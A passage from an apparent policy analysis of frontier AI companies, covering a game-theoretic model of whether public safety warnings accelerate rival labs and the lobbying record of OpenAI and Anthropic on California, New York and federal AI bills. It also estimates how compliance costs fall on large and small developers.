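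The announcement was probably good publicity on balance, though nobody has measured its effect on sales or investment. The publicity is no reason to doubt the warning. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin considered accuracy separately and put the chance that people had overstated the model's abilities at 50 percent. He had made a video about the dangers himself a few days after the announcement.

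### How a true warning can speed up a rival

The case for restricted access rests on giving defenders a head start. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, modelled a contest between an attacker and a defender who both use AI. The defender must find a flaw, write a fix, test it and wait for people to install it, while the attacker only needs a working exploit. The defender therefore benefits from getting a better model first, but gains nothing and may be worse off if both sides get it at the same time. However, the analysis includes only one AI developer. If a second developer releases a similar product sooner because of the first one's warning, the head start shrinks.

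The head start matters because fixing flaws is slow. According to The Decoder, Anthropic wrote in its first report on Project Glasswing that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, faster than organisations could fix them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source maintainers and knew of fixes for 629, or about one in eight (Anthropic, 2026).

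*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models how a rival developer responds to a warning. As in earlier models of statements with two audiences, defenders and the rival both hear it. In the model, the danger is real and the sender can prove it. But advanced laboratories make dangerous discoveries more often than others, so a warning is also some evidence that the sender is ahead. The rival then decides whether to keep to its schedule or accelerate, for example by starting a training run early.

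A confirmed danger gives the rival a reason not to rush, because an accident would hurt it too. But if the rival learns that the sender is ahead, it has a reason to hurry, as long as it can still catch up. Suppose accelerating earns the rival 10 points if the sender is advanced and nothing if it is not. Accelerating also loses the rival 2 points either way, and the confirmed danger raises that loss to 4. The rival then benefits from accelerating only if the chance that the sender is advanced is more than 4/10, or 0.4. Ding calls this threshold *u*.

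| Symbol | Meaning | Value in this example |
|---|---|---|
| *q* | Probability that a laboratory with a dangerous finding is advanced | 0.6 |
| *u* | Probability of an advanced sender at which the rival is indifferent between accelerating and waiting | 0.4 |
| K_H | What an advanced sender loses if the rival accelerates | 3 |
| K_L | What a less advanced sender loses if the rival accelerates | 1 |
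| *k* | Sender's cost of preparing the warning, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to C | Varies |
| C | Highest possible value of *k* | 10 |
| *b* | Sender's reward for warning, before costs | 2.3 or 3.45 |
| *x* | Probability that the rival accelerates after a warning | To be found |
| z_H, z_L | Shares of advanced and less advanced laboratories that warn when they have a dangerous finding | To be found |

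The reward *b* includes the sender's own benefit from a lower risk of accidents, plus anything that outsiders add, such as praise or a subsidy. A laboratory that warns gains *b*, pays *k*, and loses K_H or K_L if the rival accelerates. If it stays silent it gains nothing, and the rival keeps to its schedule. An advanced laboratory therefore warns only if *k* is less than *b* − 3*x*, and a less advanced one only if *k* is less than *b* − *x*. Since *k* is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10,

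z_H = (*b* − 3*x*) / 10 and z_L = (*b* − *x*) / 10.

Advanced laboratories warn less often because they have more to lose. The rival knows this, so a warning convinces it less than the 0.6 in the table would suggest. After a warning, it puts the probability that the sender is advanced at

0.6 z_H / (0.6 z_H + 0.4 z_L) = (0.6*b* − 1.8*x*) / (*b* − 2.2*x*).

With a reward of 2.3, the rival cannot always accelerate. If it did, an advanced laboratory would lose 3 by warning and gain at most 2.3, so it would never warn. Every warning would then come from a less advanced laboratory, and the rival would have no reason to accelerate. Nor can the rival always wait. Both kinds of laboratory would then warn equally often, and the rival would put the probability of an advanced sender at 0.6, which is high enough to make accelerating worthwhile. In the stable outcome it accelerates some of the time, which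 it is willing to do only if its estimate is exactly 0.4:

(0.6*b* − 1.8*x*) / (*b* − 2.2*x*) = 0.4

0.6*b* − 1.8*x* = 0.4*b* − 0.88*x*

0.2*b* = 0.92*x*, so *x* = *b* / 4.6.

The critical reward is therefore 4.6, and at or above it the rival always accelerates. Ding's general formula for the critical reward gives the same number:

K_H + (1 − *q*) × *u* × (K_H − K_L) / (*q* − *u*) = 3 + (0.4 × 0.4 × 2) / 0.2 = 4.6.

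| Reward *b* | Advanced laboratories that warn | Less advanced laboratories that warn | Rival's estimate that the sender is advanced | Rival accelerates after a warning | Dangerous findings that lead to acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 8% | 18% | 0.4 | 50% | 6% |
| 3.45 | 12% | 27% | 0.4 | 75% | 13.5% |
| 4.6 | 16% | 36% | 0.4 | 100% | 24% |

Raising the reward from 2.3 to 3.45 increases the number of warnings by half but more than doubles the number of accelerations. If the rival still accelerated after only half of the warnings, the higher reward would lead many more advanced laboratories to issue them. The rival's estimate of the chance that a warning came from an advanced laboratory would then rise to about 0.5, and it would want to accelerate every time. As it accelerates more often, some advanced laboratories stay silent, and the estimate falls back to 0.4. Someone who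 studied only the published warnings would see more of them, all true and from the same mix of laboratories, and could easily miss that the race had sped up.

Whether warnings make the world safer depends on how much defenders can reduce the risk. In Ding's example, each warning lowers the chance of a serious accident by 3 percentage points because people fix flaws, and each acceleration raises it by 4. At a reward of 2.3, half of warnings lead to acceleration, so the average warning lowers the risk by 1 point (3 − 0.5 × 4). At 3.45 the effects cancel out, and at 4.6 the average warning raises the risk by 1 point.

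Altman's accusation matters here even if every warning is true, because a laboratory that wants publicity may issue a warning even when doing so raises the risk of an accident. Ding proves that if a laboratory's only reward for warning is a lower risk of an accident that would also hurt the laboratory, voluntary warnings reduce that risk on average, even though some of them speed up the rival. Such a laboratory would stay silent if it expected the rival's response to do more harm than the fixes did good. Some outside reward can still be useful, because a laboratory ignores the harm that an accident does to others and may otherwise warn too rarely.

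A law that made laboratories publish every dangerous finding would also lead the rival to always accelerate, because advanced laboratories could no longer stay silent and the rival would put the probability of an advanced sender at 0.6. Confidential reports to defenders avoid this problem. Suppose a laboratory could earn 2.3 by warning in public or 2.0 by reporting in private. An advanced laboratory would warn in public only if the extra 0.3 covered its expected loss of 3*x*, so the rival can accelerate after at most one public warning in ten. If it did so more often, every advanced laboratory would report privately, and the rival would have no reason to accelerate in response to the laboratories that still warned in public.

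Ding's model is untested, and all these numbers are invented. The model also leaves out much of what happened in April. Anthropic published test scores for its AI model, so OpenAI did not have to infer from the danger alone that Anthropic was ahead. Ding's model covers only dangers that the sender can prove, so it does not apply to an executive's forecast of catastrophe. And the rival's estimate stays at exactly 0.4 only because there is one rival with one threshold. If there were several rivals, some more reluctant to accelerate than others, a higher reward would raise their estimate slightly, but it would still lead to more warnings and more frequent acceleration.

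### When the rival cannot catch up

The same news has the opposite effect if the sender's lead is too large to close. Suppose that accelerating costs the rival 6 and gains it 10 if it can still catch up, and nothing otherwise. A rival that sees a 20 percent chance that the lead is out of reach expects to gain 8, which exceeds the cost, so it accelerates. If a warning raises that chance to 60 percent, the expected gain falls to 4 and the rival gives up. Critics have this kind of deterrence in mind when they accuse developers of using fear against competitors. It also reverses the sender's incentives, because an advanced laboratory now benefits when the rival learns of its progress and so has more reason to warn than a less advanced one.

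Rivals have so far stayed closer to the leading developers than Anthropic predicted in its 2023 pitch to investors, which said that the leaders of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. OpenAI released a model with some of the same skills as Mythos about two weeks after the Mythos announcement, and developers of open-weight models have stayed only a few months behind the leaders. A large company that reads a warning as evidence of progress therefore has good reason to think that it can still catch up.

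A single warning could speed up the leading developers while discouraging smaller ones. OpenAI or Google might decide to move faster, while a start-up might read the same announcement and conclude that the frontier now requires resources it will never have.

### Did OpenAI speed up?

OpenAI's announcements in the following weeks look at first like a response to Anthropic.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
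|---|---|
| 5 February | OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex and starts Trusted Access for Cyber |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview |
| 14 April | OpenAI expands Trusted Access and introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber |
| Late April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 |
| 7 May | OpenAI gives selected defenders a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber |

On the day GPT-5.4-Cyber appeared, the programmer Simon Willison described it as apparently "OpenAI's answer to Claude Mythos", though he admitted that he had missed the February launch of OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme (Willison, 2026). *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) had presented the programme, two months before Anthropic's warning, as a way to give defenders more capable tools while limiting misuse. *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (Axios, 2026) reported that in April OpenAI planned to extend it to thousands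 of individuals and hundreds of security teams who had verified their identity. Anthropic's warning may have affected the date or size of this expansion, but it could not have prompted the programme itself.

Widening access for defenders is also different from building a more dangerous model. According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the company trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer security requests and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 itself was a more capable model, but training and testing such a model takes far longer than two weeks, so the warning could at most have brought its release forward.

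Ding concludes that public records are not enough to establish whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's schedule. That would take OpenAI's internal plans from before and after it learned about Mythos, which it may have done when the draft leaked. Ding gives a clearer example of OpenAI reacting to news of a competitor's progress. OpenAI says it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Those rumours contained no warning of danger, so the episode supports only half of Ding's argument, that news of progress can make a rival hurry.

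The two companies' access policies have since become more alike. In October Anthropic expanded its own verification programme for security professionals to three levels of access and moved the members of Project Glasswing into one of them. Anthropic had promised such a programme in April, so it was not necessarily copying the other company.

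## What do the developers ask of governments in public and in private?

A company that calls for regulation commits itself to very little until legislators write a bill. It must then decide which clauses to support and which to oppose, and it often states its position in letters, meetings and suggested amendments that the public sees late or never. Enough of this material has come out since 2023 to compare it with the companies' speeches. Meta, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz are useful comparisons because they have mostly talked about AI's benefits rather than its dangers.

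### Licences in Washington, amendments in Brussels

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI asked a Senate subcommittee to regulate his industry. He proposed a new federal agency to license AI models above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of developers that broke its safety standards. He also wanted outside audits and said the rules should not burden start-ups and open-source projects working below that level. Microsoft, then OpenAI's main investor, backed licensing later that month. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside Altman, preferred to regulate particular uses of AI and saw no need for a new agency. In June Google told the Commerce Department that existing regulators should handle AI in their own fields.

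OpenAI had already asked the EU for lighter treatment in a seven-page paper on the draft AI Act. It sent the paper to European officials in September 2022, and *Time* magazine revealed it in June 2023. The Act put its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. OpenAI argued that its GPT-3 model was not high-risk in itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. It also objected to an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work. A week after the Senate hearing, Altman said in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in the EU if it could not comply with the Act. He withdrew the threat two days later.

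The dates weaken critics' charge of hypocrisy, because OpenAI wrote the paper before it released ChatGPT and eight months before Altman testified. The two rules also covered different things. The licence Altman proposed was aimed at the most capable models, many of them still to come, while the European duties would have applied to a product OpenAI was already selling. Someone could consistently support the licence and oppose the duties. That combination also costs a company least, because a licence for future models does not affect this year's sales.

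### SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, was the first serious American test. It would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, and the original version would also have let the state sue before any harm occurred.

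OpenAI opposed the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener on 21 August that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that Congress, not the states, should deal with the risks it addressed. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise any of the bill's provisions, and that leaving California would not exempt a company because the bill covered any company doing business there. Within a week OpenAI endorsed a different California bill, on labelling AI-generated content, so it did not object to every state law on AI. Two former OpenAI employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it now that a bill had been proposed.

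Anthropic wrote in July that it would support the bill if Wiener amended it. It wanted the state to punish developers for catastrophes rather than enforce safety rules in advance, and to drop a planned new agency. Wiener accepted many of these requests, which weakened the bill. On 21 August Dario Amodei gave it lukewarm support, telling Governor Gavin Newsom that its "benefits likely outweigh its costs" but that he was not certain of this. OpenAI, by contrast, offered no amendments that would have won its support.

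The optimists also opposed the bill. Meta argued that developers would stop releasing open models if they could be liable for what other people did with them, and Google raised its own objections. Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the bill, and the start-up investor Y Combinator organised a letter from more than a hundred young companies. Wiener accused both investors of spreading false claims, including that developers could go to prison for failing to foresee misuse. Elon Musk, who owned xAI and had warned about AI for a decade, thought California should probably pass the bill. Of the three developers whose leaders spoke most about catastrophe, one opposed the bill, one weakened it before backing it, and one supported it. Newsom vetoed it in September.

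### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for preemption, a federal law that would override state laws on the same matter. In return, OpenAI proposed, developers would voluntarily cooperate with federal testing. Google also asked for preemption. In May Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI, although he had asked for something quite similar two years earlier.

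That spring the House of Representatives voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta supported the ban. Amodei opposed it in *The New York Times*, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, mainly required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic had already told California's expert working group that transparency could be a "low-cost, high-impact" way to learn about a new technology, and it endorsed the bill in September 2025. It already published most of what the bill required, so it had little to change. OpenAI did not openly oppose SB 53. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom in August that California should treat a company as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement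 with the federal government. OpenAI had done both, so he was in effect asking for an exemption.

OpenAI also subpoenaed Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, a small advocacy group that had worked on the bill. Among other things, OpenAI demanded his private messages about SB 53. Kwon said the company wanted to know who was funding Encode, which had taken Musk's side in his lawsuit against OpenAI. That may explain why OpenAI sent a subpoena, but it is a poor explanation for why it demanded messages about SB 53.

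New York's RAISE Act required similar safety plans. When the legislature passed it in June 2025, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark complained that it was too broad and that large fines for technical breaches could hurt smaller companies. State Senator Andrew Gounardes, a sponsor, replied that he had designed the bill to exclude those companies. An investor at Andreessen Horowitz called it "yet another stupid, stupid state level AI bill". The governor signed it in December after bringing it closer to California's law, and by then both Anthropic and OpenAI supported it. In June 2026 Amodei listed RAISE, SB 53 and an Illinois law, SB 315, among the laws that Anthropic had helped to pass. This is a fair description of Anthropic's role in SB 53, but it somewhat overstates its role in RAISE, which Clark had criticized when the legislature passed it.

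### What Anthropic proposed in June 2026

Amodei argued in the same essay that transparency was no longer enough. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have missed them. Now that "the risks are clearly here", he wanted regulation like that of the Federal Aviation Administration, which tests aircraft and can ground them.

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) would require large developers to test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. Developers would also have to publish a risk report at least every six months and give an independent evaluator the unredacted version, access to their best models, and answers to reasonable questions. The evaluator would publish its own review and say whether it disagreed with the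 company. To stop companies from hiring the most lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

The framework was much less definite about blocking models, and listed several options "to block or deter" dangerous ones. An agency might fine the developer, forbid it to release further models, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. It could do so if a required report was missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked time or access, or if either the company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. Possible safeguards included requiring the agency to go to court and forbidding it to act on its own view of the risk. Legislators could start with a light version and strengthen it later.

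Under the framework, Congress should not preempt state law unless it passes a regime that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures" in the document. Even then, the federal law should displace only state rules on the same narrow functions, and courts should resolve any doubt in the states' favour.

When the proposal appeared, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and was in court with the Pentagon, which had blacklisted it as a supply-chain risk. Congress was also negotiating a deal on preemption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would override state laws for three years. The bill had come out just before Anthropic's proposal, and The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* concludes that the company was trying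 to set the terms of a debate that was going ahead without it.

On 12 June the Commerce Department required a licence for the export, re-export or domestic transfer of Anthropic's two most advanced models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). No evaluator or court took part in the decision. Anthropic had to cut off every customer to comply, and it called the order "a misunderstanding".

### What the leaked draft said

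On 16 October *Politico* published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft was last edited on 29 September (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*), 17 days after Amodei called on the industry to slow down. It kept the framework's main size limits but changed much of the rest.

| Clause | Framework, June 2026 | Leaked draft, October 2026 |
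|---|---|---|
| State laws | Congress overrides them only if the federal law is at least as strong as the framework | Overrides state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |
| Who can block a model | An agency, either directly or through a court | Only a federal court, and only if the Commerce Department asks |
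| Grounds for blocking | Missing reports, an inadequate evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | A foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people |
| Weight of the evaluator's findings | A finding of significant risk is enough for the agency to seek a remedy | The court decides "without deference" to the evaluator or the department |
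| Who can be an evaluator | Government sets standards and explores licensing | Evaluators register and certify themselves |

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, adds that the developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The evaluator would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent danger. The draft did not change state laws on child safety and civil rights.

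The draft did not meet Anthropic's own condition for overriding state law. The framework asked for a federal regime at least as strong as its strongest measures, but the draft dropped the standards for evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the Commerce Department could never have set such standards later, or defined what counts as a safe model. The draft would also have overridden SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, the three laws Amodei had said Anthropic helped to pass.

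Hashim compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in July. Their bill would override much the same state laws, but it includes standards and licensing for evaluators. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that without these, evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Hashim thought Anthropic's draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on AI companies' security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

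The court standard probably mattered most. The draft required the court to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Calvin objected that it did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. Suppose that halting a model would cost these groups $2 billion in total, and that leaving it in use carries a 5 percent chance of $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is 0.05 × $100 billion = $5 billion, so the halt is worthwhile. But the draft required the court to consider the $2 billion without requiring it to consider the $5 billion, and a judge might well decide that a danger with a 5 percent chance of happening is not "imminent".

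### Anthropic's defence

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that weekend. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his reply and answers it point by point. Cimino said that a few congressional offices had wanted to know what the framework would look like as a bill, and that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic hoped to see in law. Mowshowitz thought this made matters worse, because a first draft tends to become the starting point for bargaining, so this one suggested that Anthropic would accept a law as weak as the draft or weaker.

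Cimino said Anthropic wanted preemption of state laws to be "scalpel-like" and would revise the wording. He said states should keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut a model down. He also said that some members of Congress had deep reservations about passing a law that did not limit regulation by either the states or the federal government. Those reservations are a reasonable defence of including preemption, but they don't explain why the draft offered so little in exchange.

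Cimino defended the court standard by comparing it with the emergency powers that regulators have over dangerous workplaces and chemicals. He said the power to halt a model was substantial and needed protection against abuse. Mowshowitz answered that an accident with frontier AI might be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue afterwards. He noted that even in workplace safety, the government can get a temporary restraining order without first notifying the company. He also worried that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

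Cimino was right that the draft took its damage and casualty figures from California's SB 53. The framework had pointed to the same definition in June. But SB 53 uses those figures to decide which risks a company has to write about. They may be sensible for that purpose and still be much too high for deciding when the government can stop a model, which is how the draft used them. Mowshowitz accepted that the figures had always been a compromise, but thought the Hugging Face incident had given legislators reason to ask for lower ones.

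In Hashim's account, "a capricious executive branch" had targeted Anthropic, and the company was now protecting itself. That motive fits the insistence on a court. But Cimino said the draft would not replace the government's export controls, which the Commerce Department had used in June. If so, the draft would not prevent another order like the June one. Fear of the White House doesn't explain the self-certified evaluators or the limits on state legislatures.

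On 7 December Amodei acknowledged mistakes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, he said that the document was short of a formal bill, that his team had gone beyond its task, that he had not read the text, and that it went too far on state laws. If he had not read it, the draft is weak evidence of his motives. It is still good evidence of what Anthropic's lobbyists believed the company wanted, and Cimino had defended much of it in October as a translation of the framework.

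### What they spend

American companies have to report what they spend on lobbying the federal government. The totals cover every subject and do not show which side of a bill a company took.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $0.3 million | $1.8 million | $3.0 million |
| Anthropic | $0.3 million | $0.7 million | $3.1 million |
| Meta | $19.3 million | $24.4 million | $26.3 million |

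Meta's lobbying totals also cover privacy, children's safety and other issues, so they overstate its spending on AI lobbying. Still, the two companies best known for warning about AI spent far less on lobbying than Meta, which rarely gives such warnings.

Campaign money is easier to assign to a side. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes most state regulation of AI and wants a single national framework, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main donors were Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta planned to spend about $65 million on state elections through its own committees. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards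 and opposes preemption without strong federal rules.

OpenAI itself did not fund Leading the Future, and Brockman gave as an individual. But his money supported a campaign against the kind of law that OpenAI had publicly accepted by the end of 2025. Anthropic's $20 million is stronger evidence than its essays that it supports regulation, because the money paid for advertisements against opponents of regulation. The donation also makes the leaked draft harder to explain, since by September Anthropic's lobbyists were offering Congress a kind of preemption that Public First Action had taken Anthropic's money to resist.

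### Strict rules or weak ones?

Sacks says the companies want strict rules that only they can afford, while Calvin and Hashim say Anthropic supports regulation in principle but weakens it in practice. These accusations are hard to reconcile because a rule that is cheap to comply with cannot keep many rivals out. Evidence for the second accusation therefore usually counts against the first.

Altman's licensing proposal is the best evidence for Sacks's view, because a licence controls entry directly, and Stigler thought industries valued that kind of regulation most. But Altman asked for small developers to be exempt, and OpenAI later lobbied against requiring approval before release. Anthropic also mostly asked for lighter rules. It asked California to drop provisions for enforcement before any harm occurred, raised concerns about fines on small companies in New York, and wrote a federal draft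 that would let evaluators certify themselves. Neither company asks legislators in the published letters or drafts to remove an exemption for small firms, which would be the clearest sign of an attempt to exclude them.

The second accusation fits OpenAI well from 2024 onwards. Its requests about the wording of laws came to resemble those of Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz, although Altman continued to talk about danger and they mostly did not. Companies evidently do not need to frighten anyone to ask for lighter rules. Altman's warnings may even have made it harder for OpenAI to get them, because critics could quote his testimony against the company.

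Anthropic fits this pattern less well. If it only wanted weak regulation, it would have welcomed the ten-year ban on state laws and kept its $20 million. It has consistently asked for more regulation than its competitors have, but less than its own warnings seem to call for. In 2024 it said it wasn't asking for more because nobody yet knew enough to write good rules. Amodei withdrew that argument in June 2026, but three months later his lobbyists finished a draft that still relied on waiting until a catastrophe was imminent.

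## Who would bear the cost of the proposed rules?

Testing the charge that safety rules protect rich AI developers from poorer ones requires knowing which companies a rule covers and how much compliance would cost them, but does not require knowing anyone's motives.

### Which developers the rules cover

Most of these rules combine a compute threshold with a revenue test. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that thresholds often exempt some companies from burdensome duties to encourage innovation.

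| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Anthropic's proposal, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (operations) | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²³ for basic duties, over 10²⁵ for safety duties | Over 10²⁵ |
| Revenue or spending test | Full duties only above $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates | Same as California | None | Over $500 million in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year on AI research |
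| Exemptions | None for particular kinds of developer | Universities doing academic research, and a public research consortium | See next row | None for particular kinds of developer |
| Open-weight models | Same duties | Same duties | Free and open-source models escape the transparency duties unless they pose "systemic risk" | Same duties |

SB 53 places some requirements on smaller developers too. Its text, reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires anyone who releases a model above the compute threshold to publish basic facts about it and report serious incidents. Only companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

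The law also forbids all these developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they made them reasonably and in good faith. Developers can therefore now be fined for some claims that used to carry no penalty. But the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or about 0.0015 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate of $17 billion per quarter.

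Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the December 2025 version of New York's law covered companies that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. It also required a yearly outside audit. In March 2026 the state replaced the spending test with California's revenue test and dropped the audit.

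That change helped some very well-funded newcomers. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* pointed out that a spending test would reach developers that train large models without earning revenue, such as Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence. Under the amended law, such a company has only the lighter duties. Anthropic's proposal would cover it once it spent $1 billion a year on research. A company with that budget can afford to write reports, even if the proposal could look like an attempt to burden newcomers.

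The EU's rules are the most likely to cover a small developer because they have no revenue test. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that training a model with 10²⁵ operations cost tens of millions of euros. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, the Commission can also apply the safety duties to a model trained with less compute if it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

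The proposed rules would create a problem for developers of open-weight models that a revenue test does not solve. The AI Alliance, an industry group that IBM and Meta launched, called the original RAISE Act unworkable for open-source developers. These developers can publish a risk report as easily as anyone else, but one remedy in Anthropic's proposal, restricting a model already in use, cannot work once people have downloaded the model. A regulator worried about an open-weight model would have to block its release, but could allow the release of a competitor's hosted model and intervene later. This difference in treatment reflects a real difference in risk, but it still favours companies that keep their weights private.

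### What compliance might cost

The most detailed estimate comes from The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which estimated the cost of complying with an early, strict draft of the EU's rules. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the estimate was about €644,000 for extra internal testing, €410,000 for outside evaluation, and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. These add up to €1.41 million, or 0.07 percent of the assumed investment in the model. For a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, the total was €0.82 million, or 1.34 percent of the assumed investment.

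The Future Society used these figures to argue for stricter rules. Its percentages look small partly because it counted the full purchase price of the chips when it put the investment in GPT-4 at €457 million. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) quotes Epoch AI's estimate of $41 million for the training run alone. Compliance costs of about $1.1 million would be 2.7 percent of that. For DeepSeek's $5.6 million training run, compliance costs of $1 million would be 18 percent, though that run was only part of the model's total cost.

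American estimates are lower because they concern reporting. The Commerce Department estimated in the Federal Register (2024) that a proposed rule on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and on very large computing clusters would take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year. It expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies, all well-resourced. If there were 15, they would average about 333 hours each. The rule never took effect.

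*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, used several language models to estimate the work needed to comply with the original RAISE Act. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. This is weak evidence, but official figures may not be much better. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?* calls compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable".

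These figures allow a rough comparison between companies. If staff time costs $200 an hour, the highest estimate for a transparency law, 2,810 hours, comes to $562,000 in the first year.

Testing and outside evaluation would cost more. If a developer released two models a year at The Future Society's highest cost figure, that would cost about $3.1 million. If ten evaluators also spent eleven weeks at the company twice a year, at The Future Society's rate of $3,000 a day each, they would cost $3.3 million (10 evaluators × 55 working days × 2 visits × $3,000), for a total of $6.4 million a year. METR's recent assessment of Anthropic lasted eleven weeks, but the team size is an assumption.

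| Company | Annual revenue | Transparency law ($0.56 million) | Testing and evaluation ($6.4 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer (Anthropic's third quarter × 4) | $68 billion | 0.0008% | 0.009% |
| Smallest company above a $500 million revenue test | $500 million | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| Well-funded newcomer (assumed revenue) | $20 million | 2.8% | 32% |
| Small firm (assumed revenue) | $5 million | 11% | 128% |

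If every developer had to do the same work, the charge against safety rules would be correct. As a share of revenue, the newcomer's costs would be 3,400 times Anthropic's, and it could not pay for testing and evaluation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from studies of Europe's privacy law. One study found that the law reduced technology firms' profits by only 2.1 percent, but the costs fell mainly on small firms. The review therefore favours reserving the heaviest duties for the largest companies.

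SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and Anthropic's proposal all do this. A company with just over $500 million in revenue would spend about 0.1 percent of it complying with a transparency law, which is too little to make staying small worthwhile. Measuring the cost against revenue also overstates the burden on a newcomer funded by investors. If it had raised $2 billion, $6.4 million would be 0.3 percent of the amount raised. A House discussion draft from June 2026 would have covered smaller companies. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reports that the draft's lower tier began at $50 million in revenue, where $562,000 would be 1.1 percent.

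The table does not include the cost of delay. A start-up waiting for permission to release its only model may run out of money, while a large developer can fund itself by selling its existing products. Licensing of the kind Sam Altman proposed in 2023 could therefore exclude competitors even if the paperwork cost almost nothing. The two state laws do not require developers to get permission before releasing a model.

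### Fixed thresholds and cheaper computing

Andreessen Horowitz's *SB 1047 What You Need to Know with Anjney Midha* argues that the bill's fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations would soon cover many more models, including those of small developers, because computing is getting cheaper and algorithms are becoming more efficient. Cheaper computing does let more developers reach the threshold, but more efficient algorithms let a developer build an equally capable model with fewer operations, which may keep it below the threshold.

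Suppose that the price of an operation falls by 30 percent a year and that the number of operations needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At DeepSeek's price per operation, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $170 million today. After three years:

- The same run costs 170 × 0.7³ = $58 million, so more companies can afford to cross the threshold.
- A model as capable as today's needs only 10²⁶ / 3³ = 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations. It costs about $2 million and falls below every threshold in the first table except the EU's basic one.

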